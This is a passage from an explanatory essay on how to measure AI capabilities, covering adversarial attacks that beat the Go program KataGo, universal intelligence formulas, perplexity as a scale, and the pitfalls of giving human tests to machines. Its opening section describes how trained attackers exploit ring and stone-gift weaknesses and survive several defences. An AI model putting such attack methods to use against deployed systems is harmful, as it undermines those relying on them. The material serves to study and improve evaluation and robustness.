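KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with threatened rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The table gives their results. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

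| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on more positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
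| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. Testing only for rings would have missed this weakness.

In each of the nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. This made the program harder to beat. A separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won most of its games at 512 visits but hardly any at 4,096.

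The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of points, in case that design caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it matches top human players at 32,768 visits, yet it lost 78% of its games at twice that number. Another type of network might do better, but this result makes the learning method a more likely cause than the original network design.

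The successful ring attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences minor, and can defend against all the versions about as easily once they can defend against one. KataGo's defences did not carry over between versions in the same way. Its developer commented in the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board* that two of the seemingly new attacks were still ring attacks. People may also miss the point of a lesson, but few who play Go better than professionals would need to learn the defence separately for each size of ring.

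These results concern versions of KataGo up to May 2024, and later versions may be stronger. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go programs should be easy to defend, because an attacker can only place stones or pass, and on average the program plays far better than people. Tseng and colleagues point out that carefully chosen inputs also cause image classifiers and language models to fail badly.

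### Properties without a human counterpart

Tests borrowed from psychology usually assume one test-taker with one memory, who sits the test once at roughly human speed. Software need not fit that description. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. The right-hand column below gives the closest human equivalent of each.

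| Advantage | What it allows | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Reading and speaking |
| Processing speed | Faster reasoning, or many lines of reasoning at once | Thinking, mostly one line at a time |
| Working memory and memorisation | Holding far more material in use, and memorising large parts of the internet | Short-term and long-term memory |
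| Independence from hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | None |
| Exact copying | Duplicating, pausing and restoring a system with everything it has learned | None |
| Sharing of experience | Passing on recorded experience, or the changes that training makes to a model | Teaching, with much lost on the way |

An AI's speed and memory differ from a human's in degree, so an evaluator can often extend a human test to measure them. For example, the evaluator can use longer lists in a digit-span test, in which people repeat back a list of numbers. An AI's ability to run as many copies requires a different kind of test, because the result depends on how many copies take part and how they work together.

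Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem on 5% of its attempts, and a quick check shows whether a solution works. The model would score 5% on a single-attempt test, which looks like failure. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. An employer could give the problem to 100 programmers, but would first have to find and train them. A model's operator can start 100 copies at once and stop them when one succeeds.

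Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the model makes the same mistake every time, a hundred copies do no better than one. Copies also share any weakness an opponent can exploit. The Go expert learned from games against one KataGo network and then beat a bot that someone else had set up, because both had the same flaw. Two human professionals of equal strength would be unlikely to share a weakness so completely.

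Genewein and colleagues describe what digital systems can do in principle, and not every current system has all six advantages to a useful degree. Sharing is also limited, because a record of someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that the slowness of human communication is partly a strength. Because people can pass on so little at a time, they have to form compact, general ideas. A machine without this bottleneck might not form such ideas, or might form very different ones. If Lawrence is right, a machine with an enormous memory could also have weaknesses that a memory test would not reveal.

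### What people care about

People care about only a small part of what a machine might do, which is the best reason to leave most of it untested. A hospital needs to know whether a system reads scans correctly, not how it scores on a game that nobody plays. Chollet limits his measure to human-relevant tasks. Genewein and colleagues use a theoretical measure that covers every task a computer could perform, but for anyone who finds this too broad, they suggest restricting it to tasks of "current and future human interest", either by excluding other tasks or by giving them less weight. They also define superintelligence in terms of tasks that people care about.

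Abilities that humans lack can still affect them. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. A skilled person can find one such flaw, but nobody can find a thousand quickly. Anyone who depends on a Linux server has reason to care whether a machine can, especially if an attacker might use it.

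It is also hard to tell in advance which abilities will matter. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, could already predict the next piece of ordinary text better than people can. Few people wanted that ability for its own sake, and a list of tasks that interest people might well have left it out. Yet developers made today's chatbots by training larger models on the same task and then training them further.

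A weakness that rarely matters in ordinary use can matter a great deal once someone looks for it. A player who uses KataGo to review normal games will seldom see a threatened ring, so the flaw does little harm there, but an opponent who knows about it can produce a ring in almost every game. How often a failure occurs in everyday use is therefore a poor guide to its importance when someone can gain by causing it, as in fraud detection or computer security.

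This reply to the objection gives evaluators a reason to test for abilities and failures that have consequences for people, whether or not any person shares them, and to keep some of the budget for exploring. Evaluators still don't need to care equally about every possible task. They can ignore a machine's ability to recite a million random digits backwards if it has no consequences, however far it exceeds human memory.

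### Choosing tasks from a space too large to sample

Even the tasks with consequences for people are too numerous to test one by one. General-purpose systems make this worse because users can combine tasks freely. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, John Burden gives the example of solving an equation through Latin poetry. He points out that the number of tests needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If tasks vary in two ways, with ten settings for each, testing every combination takes 100 tests. If they vary in ten ways, it takes ten billion tests, which would last more than 300 years at one test per second.

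Evaluators therefore need a principle for choosing tasks, rather than drawing them at random from the whole space. Burden proposes measuring capabilities that explain performance across many tasks. For a program that solves mazes, an evaluator could vary the size and layout, find the largest maze the program reliably solves, and use the result to predict how it will do on new mazes. The percentage of mazes solved can't be used this way, because it depends on which mazes were in the test. If the model of the capability is right, evaluators can run a few hundred well-chosen tests instead of billions.

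The approach depends on knowing which features make a task hard, and Burden admits that these are difficult to choose, partly because training can produce strategies that nobody expected. He asks what it would mean if the chess computer Deep Blue could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Something similar happened with KataGo. An evaluator trying to predict its results would naturally have varied opponent strength and board size, but would probably not have thought of rings. Tests on small boards would also have been falsely reassuring, since the original ring attacker won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines.

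A second way to choose tasks is to search for failures directly, as Wang and colleagues did. The method didn't require a theory of what makes Go hard, because training pushed their attacking program towards whatever beat KataGo. It did require access to KataGo's network and about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. If a search finds no weakness, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Burden also warns that retraining a model to fix one fault in effect produces a new system, which evaluators then have to test again. And a search for failures doesn't reveal unfamiliar abilities unless someone designs it to look for those too.

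How an evaluator presents a task can also hide an ability. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) recall the case of Kate Allatt, whom people assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. They had found an interface that let her show an ability she already had. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that a universal test should keep the task identical for every kind of system and adapt only the interface, without giving away part of the solution or hiding part of the problem. Because nobody knows in advance which interface and speed will suit an unfamiliar system, the test has to try several and adjust to the responses, which adds more combinations to the search. They propose defining the ability first, as a set of computational tasks with a scoring rule, so that the tasks don't depend on any one species, and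 only then looking for ways to give those tasks to people, animals or machines.

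## Can intelligence be scored without reference to people?

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence by performance in every environment that a computer program could simulate. The calculation uses no human scores.

Legg and Hutter decided against a norm-referenced scale like IQ, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the reference group would change with every advance in technology. They took their testing method from animal research. Nobody can explain to a rat what its task in a maze is, so researchers give it food when it does the right thing. A machine may not understand instructions either, so Legg and Hutter's measure also uses rewards. They acknowledge that this makes low scores ambiguous, because the test-taker may have failed to solve the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

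### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter surveyed about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. They interact in repeated cycles, in which the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward could be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

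Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the formula for an agent's score, which in slightly simplified notation is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses actions |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments that a program can simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1 |
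| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in μ, on average |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of machine matters because a program's length depends on the programming language.

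Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights have to shrink somehow, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would make the sum infinite. Legg and Hutter tie them to complexity because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is best. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker picks the shape that continues a sequence, and the right answer follows from the simplest pattern.

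Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A does well in the two simpler ones and badly in the most complex one. Agent B is mediocre in the two simpler ones and perfect in the most complex one.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Third | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
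| Weighted sum | | | 0.341 | 0.256 |

A's score is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.03125, or about 0.341. B's perfect result in the third environment adds only 0.031 to its total. With equal weights, B would have won, with an average of 0.73 to A's 0.63.

The highest possible score on the scale belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat this kind of agent as the end point of a continuum of machine intelligence. Human level is then a point along that continuum and has no special role in defining the scale.

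The weighting by simplicity is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is about making decisions when data are missing, supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Missing data can make the simplest assumption unreliable. If a clinic hears back from only half its patients, the others may have stayed away because the treatment failed. The simplest assumption is that they did as well as those who replied, but its simplicity is not evidence that it is true.

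The weights also fall very fast as complexity increases. An environment with a complexity of 40 bits, the length of five characters of text, has a weight of less than one in a trillion. A realistic simulation of a hospital would need a far longer program, so skill at running a hospital would by itself add practically nothing to the score. Complex environments can count for more together because there are so many of them, but only for an agent whose skills carry over from one to the next. This may be the right result for a measure of general intelligence, but someone who wants to know whether a machine can run a hospital will learn little from the score.

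### The choice of reference machine

Now suppose we use a different reference machine, whose language makes the third environment easy to describe and the first hard. The complexities become 5, 3 and 2 bits. Both agents earn the same rewards as before, but A now scores 0.166 and B scores 0.344, so changing the programming language has reversed their ranking.

Legg and Veness give more realistic examples. Using Lisp, a language designed for handling lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and a developer who wanted a higher score would work on those. Using Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. There is no standard universal machine that everyone could agree to use.

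One machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity, K, by at most the length of the translator. But the environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so with a 100-bit translator, the weight could change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, a co-inventor of the measure, proved in 2015 that any agent a computer can run, however foolish, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. On such a machine, a very short program describes an environment that gives reward only while the agent behaves exactly as the favoured agent would, and that environment dominates the sum. Other machines put AIXI itself near the bottom. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

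The proof uses machines that nobody would choose in good faith. Legg and Veness had expected the choice of machine to matter, but perhaps not enough to make a useful test impossible if the machine was fairly natural. The proof doesn't refute this, but somebody now has to decide which machines are natural, and therefore what counts as simple, even though the formula contains no human scores.

Like Chollet's measure, this score depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general. Running all programs in order of length until one simulates the environment doesn't work, because some programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A shorter program that is still running might eventually simulate the environment too. A program that works therefore gives only an upper limit on K, and that limit can be far too high. For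 example, an ordinary file compressor finds no pattern in the first million digits of pi, but a program of a few lines can print them all.

### Tests that a computer can run

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They create environments by generating random programs bit by bit, instead of listing environments and calculating their complexity. A given program is half as likely to be generated as one that is one bit shorter, so the sampling supplies the weights. The agent's score is its average reward over the sampled environments.

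Their reference machine uses BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, plus an instruction they added that produces random values. They stop any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, so that they don't wait for programs that never finish. About 90% of the programs respond in time. They also run each program twice, the second time with rewards and penalties swapped, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

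A machine this simple produces small mathematical and logical puzzles, which Legg and Veness compare to those in some IQ tests. They would have preferred environments that resemble the real world, and suggest that a more complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, but such machines are much harder to build. AIQ therefore measures how well an agent learns to handle abstract puzzles. The formula cannot establish whether that predicts how the agent would do in an office or a laboratory, which is a question of construct validity.

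Other researchers have used complexity to set the difficulty of test questions. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed a version of K that can be calculated because it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that prints a sequence in 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30. Any better program must finish in fewer than 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, so the search for one must end. In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used such a measure to construct letter series such as *a, d, g, j*, where the next letter is *m*. Psychologists normally measure a question's difficulty by counting how many people get it wrong. Here the difficulty is calculated, so questions can be made harder than any person can answer.

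A recent example is *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, which offers an open-ended, "human-agnostic" test of claims about AGI and superintelligence. It measures whether a model can find a compact description of data and use it to make predictions. A program that prints a stored copy of a sequence hasn't compressed it, while a program that generates the sequence from a short rule has, and can use the same rule to continue it.

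Such tests don't account for how hard a pattern is to find. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Kolmogorov complexity, like Claude Shannon's older measure of information, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Encryption software, for example, can use a short program and a short secret key to produce a stream of bits that, as far as cryptographers know, no feasible computer can tell from coin tosses. Because the stream's complexity is low, the Legg–Hutter formula gives a fairly high weight to an environment that rewards predicting it, yet no real agent would do better than chance. Adding the running time, as Levin did, doesn't solve this, because the program runs quickly for anyone who has the key.

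In 2026, Genewein and colleagues returned to the original idea and called for benchmarks that do not stop at human level. Such benchmarks need tasks that can become harder without limit and a way to score answers that no person could have given. Randomly generated programs meet both conditions, since longer programs can produce harder environments and the program itself computes the rewards. But few people would care about most of the results, so Genewein and colleagues suggested restricting the measure to tasks of human interest.

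This partly supports Chollet's position that a measure of intelligence needs a scope and that the scope should be human. In the toy case, if people cared equally about the first and third environments and not at all about the second, B would win by 0.8 to 0.5. If they cared only about the first and second, A would win by 0.9 to 0.6. Human interests would decide the ranking, much as the reference machine did before, but people can debate their interests in public, which is hard to do with programming languages.

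Restricting the tasks bases the test on people, but the score in each environment is still the reward the agent earns there, which can be more than any person would earn. The restricted measure also sets no condition on what the agent knows at the start, whereas Chollet's measure uses human starting knowledge as the standard.

### Prediction as a scale

Developers of language models already have a score that a computer can calculate without a human baseline. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The score, called the loss, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

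Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a language model's loss is calculated. The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it after the first three words. The average over all tokens in the text is the model's loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of one in four, the loss on that token is 1.39, or 2 bits with base-2 logarithms. Perplexity reverses the logarithm and gives 4, the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely tokens.

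Models divide text into tokens differently, which can distort comparisons of their loss per token. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, which is a loss of 2 bits. A second model splits the word into "choc", to which it gives a probability of 0.3125, and "olate", to which it then gives 0.8. Multiplying the two also gives 0.25, so both models predict the word equally well. But the second model's 2 bits are spread over two tokens, so its loss per token is half as high. Dividing by characters instead avoids the problem. The word and the space before it have ten characters, so both models have a loss of 0.2 bits per character.

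Bits per character, a measure of prediction loss, also help set a practical upper limit on a text's complexity, K. With a standard coding method, a model that averages 0.8 bits per character on a text of a million characters can compress it to about 800,000 bits and restore it exactly. The compressed file, the model and the decoding software together form a program that prints the text, so their combined length is an upper limit on K.

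In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models at next-token prediction in two experiments. In one, people guessed the next token. In the other, they judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, and by how much, so that their perplexity could be estimated. In both, people did consistently worse than even GPT-3 Ada, a small model that was far behind people at most useful tasks. Models therefore pass human level on loss early and without any visible change, which makes loss convenient for measuring models beyond that level. The same result shows that a model can have a better loss than a person without being more capable. Much of the loss comes from details that hardly matter to a reader, such as whether a writer chose "begin" or "start".

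Scoring a model by its loss on human text also depends on people, because they wrote the text. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains that minimising this loss is equivalent to lasting as long as possible in a Turing test. A model with a perfect score would therefore imitate human writers perfectly. If a model's loss is 0.01 bits per token above the lowest possible value, a judge who knows exactly how likely a person would be to write each token gains roughly 0.01 bits of evidence per token. The judge then needs about 1,000 tokens to reach odds of a thousand to one that the writer is a machine. Halving the gap doubles the number of tokens needed.

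Predicting what people write can require abilities beyond a person's. A textbook author can multiply two large prime numbers and print the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying them. Developers can also measure a model's loss on data that isn't about people, such as weather records or the output of a telescope.

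### From loss to useful ability

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the intelligence of current systems is "not directly comparable to human intelligence" and that it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable they are. Two months later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. He proposed that developers use perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published its own record along with the proposal.

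In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed results from 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI. The models were tested on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

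The change of pace could have several causes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord, it reports, suspects a measurement artefact. The post describes this as doubtful but possible, because the set of test code is small. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), accepts the jump and suggests that, because OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, improvements from that whole period may have arrived at once. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects catching up, and extending it into the future would be a mistake.

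How well a model predicts text also depends on its training data. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), who trained models on text collections from different years in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, could not compare the models by their loss on one fixed dataset. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

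Even an accurate loss describes only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Loss therefore misses much of the improvement in OpenAI's own models. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a model trained to reason before it answers. Their losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149.

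The mismatch also runs the other way. Loss has broken from its earlier trend since the beginning of 2026, but two indices of capability have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens as they work on a problem, which loss does not measure.

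In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't capture. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, so that he could measure the loss of the underlying base models himself and adjust it for differences in tokens. He then predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its loss and release date. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models were improving overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Measuring loss on code, web text and other material gave similar results, which eases the worry about training data for these models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such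 as OpenAI's.

Loss can also be a poor guide to ability because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the crucial step in repairing a program, and a new model raises its probability of getting that token right from 1% to 90%. This would help a programmer a great deal, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.00045. If another model gets slightly better at guessing the layout of the code, going from 80% to 85% on a third of all tokens, its loss falls by 0.020, about 45 times as much. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

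Bits per character is a sound unit. It is a ratio scale on which zero means perfect prediction, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 halves the size of the compressed text, whoever measures it. This does not mean that ability has doubled. Nobody knows how low loss on ordinary text can go, because writers make some choices that no predictor could foresee. If the lowest possible loss is 0.5 bits per character, going from 0.7 to 0.6 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the same step removes a quarter.

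Developers could also make the figure misleading on purpose if a rule limited how low it may go. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be arbitrarily capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter. Within one family of models, with the same test text and similar training, a lower loss is good evidence of a stronger base model. Finding out what the finished system can do still requires testing it on tasks, and Ivanov's own conversion from loss to capability relies on an index made of benchmarks.

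## Do tests made for people work on machines?

Many of the tasks developers use to test finished systems come from exams and psychological tests designed for people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, compared the model's results on the SAT, the GRE and other American admissions tests with those of human candidates. As with the bar exam, a good score is a sign that a person has other abilities, but it may not be a sign that a machine has them.

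Universities use admissions tests that take a few hours to predict how well applicants will do over years of study. According to *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, they take a good result as a sign of subject knowledge, work ethic and general skill at solving problems. The test covers only a little of each, but someone who can solve unfamiliar algebra problems in two minutes can usually follow a lecture and write a lab report. Universities can check the inference by comparing students' scores with their later grades.

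That check holds only for the kind of people who took part in it. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) explain that psychologists try out their questions on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and revise the questions until they work in that group. Outside that group, the same questions may measure something else. For example, a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, at least partly because it cannot read.

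### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if test-takers with the same level of the underlying ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues use a simple model of a single question to explain the idea:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

The trait is the ability or characteristic that the question is meant to measure. The loading is how much the answer changes as the trait rises, and the noise is everything else that affects the answer. Under strong invariance, the baseline and the loading are the same in both groups.

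If an arithmetic test includes a question about cricket scores, people who have never watched cricket will do worse on it than people who are equally good at arithmetic but know the game, so their baseline for that question is lower. If a language model has memorised the question, it will answer correctly however good or bad its arithmetic is. The loading is then zero, and we learn nothing about the model's arithmetic from its answer.

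Sühr and colleagues compared loadings for people and GPT-4 on a personality test with 60 statements. One statement, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a published sample of 470 people, its loading was 0.60. On a standardised scale, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, in this case 36%. When GPT-4 took the test 100 times, the statement's loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6% of the variation.

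This comparison is rough because the 470 people had different personalities, while the 100 runs all came from one model that chooses its words partly at random. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the statements, so the researchers had to leave those statements out. They accept that treating a model as a population is disputable.

Average scores could have hidden the difference. Human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on this test's scale from 1 to 5. If half the statements for a trait are worded in reverse, a model that strongly agrees with everything scores 5 on one half and 1 on the other. Its average is then 3, which is within the range of the human averages.

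Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law can therefore raise its average score far more than training it on chemistry, though there is no reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence.

### Passing by other means

Memorisation is hard to rule out because developers train language models on text from much of the web, including published tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of two benchmarks were in GPT-4's training data, as Ananya reports in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. A model may also do well by combining answers to similar questions. Developers can also build the solution to a known test into a program, so Chollet recommends borrowing the methods of psychological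 testing but not the tests.

Other models use shortcuts, which are clues left in a test by accident. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from 2011, the solver has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In one pair of sentences, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. Answering should require knowing about trees and roofs, but a model could choose the roof for "repaired" because people write about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees.

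To test for such clues, Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the sentences so that they no longer made sense. Ananya reports that RoBERTa, a language model that had sometimes scored above 80% on the original test, still chose the right answer at least 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was getting some of the answers from something other than common sense.

### Failing for other reasons

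Low scores can also mislead. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers allow for such cases in people but seldom in language models. They call this anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without a good reason. The opposite error is anthropomorphism, or crediting models with human qualities on too little evidence.

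In one test, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked language models to choose the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", by answering 1 or 2. They also measured directly which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. The models often did better on the direct measure, because answering a question about grammar requires other abilities besides knowing grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar case, in which a model could not answer in the format required by a test of understanding other people's false beliefs, but may have shown that understanding in the probabilities it gave to different answers.

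Unequal instructions can have the same effect. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A model that must answer immediately is also at a disadvantage, like a student doing a long calculation without pen and paper.

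Sometimes the evaluator expects too much. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for comparing other minds with an inflated picture of human ability. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), this could mean expecting near-perfect accuracy from a machine on a grammar test while ignoring people's mistakes.

Researchers have to test explanations like these, because they could otherwise use them to excuse any failure. Hu, Frank and Lampinen each removed a suspected obstacle and saw scores improve. Whether an obstacle matters also depends on who is using the results. A programmer whose software has to read the answer cares if a model breaks the required format, while a psychologist may not.

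### Lessons from a horse

Scientists who study animals and infants know both kinds of error well, because their subjects can't explain what they are doing. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, draws on their methods in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

Her example of a control experiment is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and identify composers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. He could do so even when his trainer was away, and in 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then changed the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. Questioners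 made these changes without knowing it, and Pfungst could not suppress his own.

Mitchell proposes six principles for testing machines:

- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other beings. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
- Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design control experiments for the alternatives.
- Vary the test in ways that should not matter to someone who has the ability.
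- Investigate the mechanism that produces the answers.
- Distinguish performance from competence.
- Analyse failures, and publish negative results.

One control experiment is often not enough. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill over one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only after being helped, and found that infants chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The original team replied in 2015 that the second group's changes to the scenes might have kept infants from seeing what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says such exchanges are common in psychology but rare in AI evaluation.

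### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on several kinds of analogy problem. Some problems used strings of letters. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*. Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 was relying on its training data. Their *Response* (2023) showed that it did much worse than people when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order.

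Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. Each problem came with its alphabet, so the solver didn't have to remember it. They gave 14 problems each to 263 people recruited online, and also tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some problems added further changes, such as replacing letters with numbers or reversing their order. The table gives average accuracy over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

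| Further changes | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

GPT-3's 33.3% excludes the symbol alphabets, but the other scores in that row include them. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with any changed alphabet, especially one made of symbols. The difference between people and models is less clear on the harder problems because people did badly on those too.

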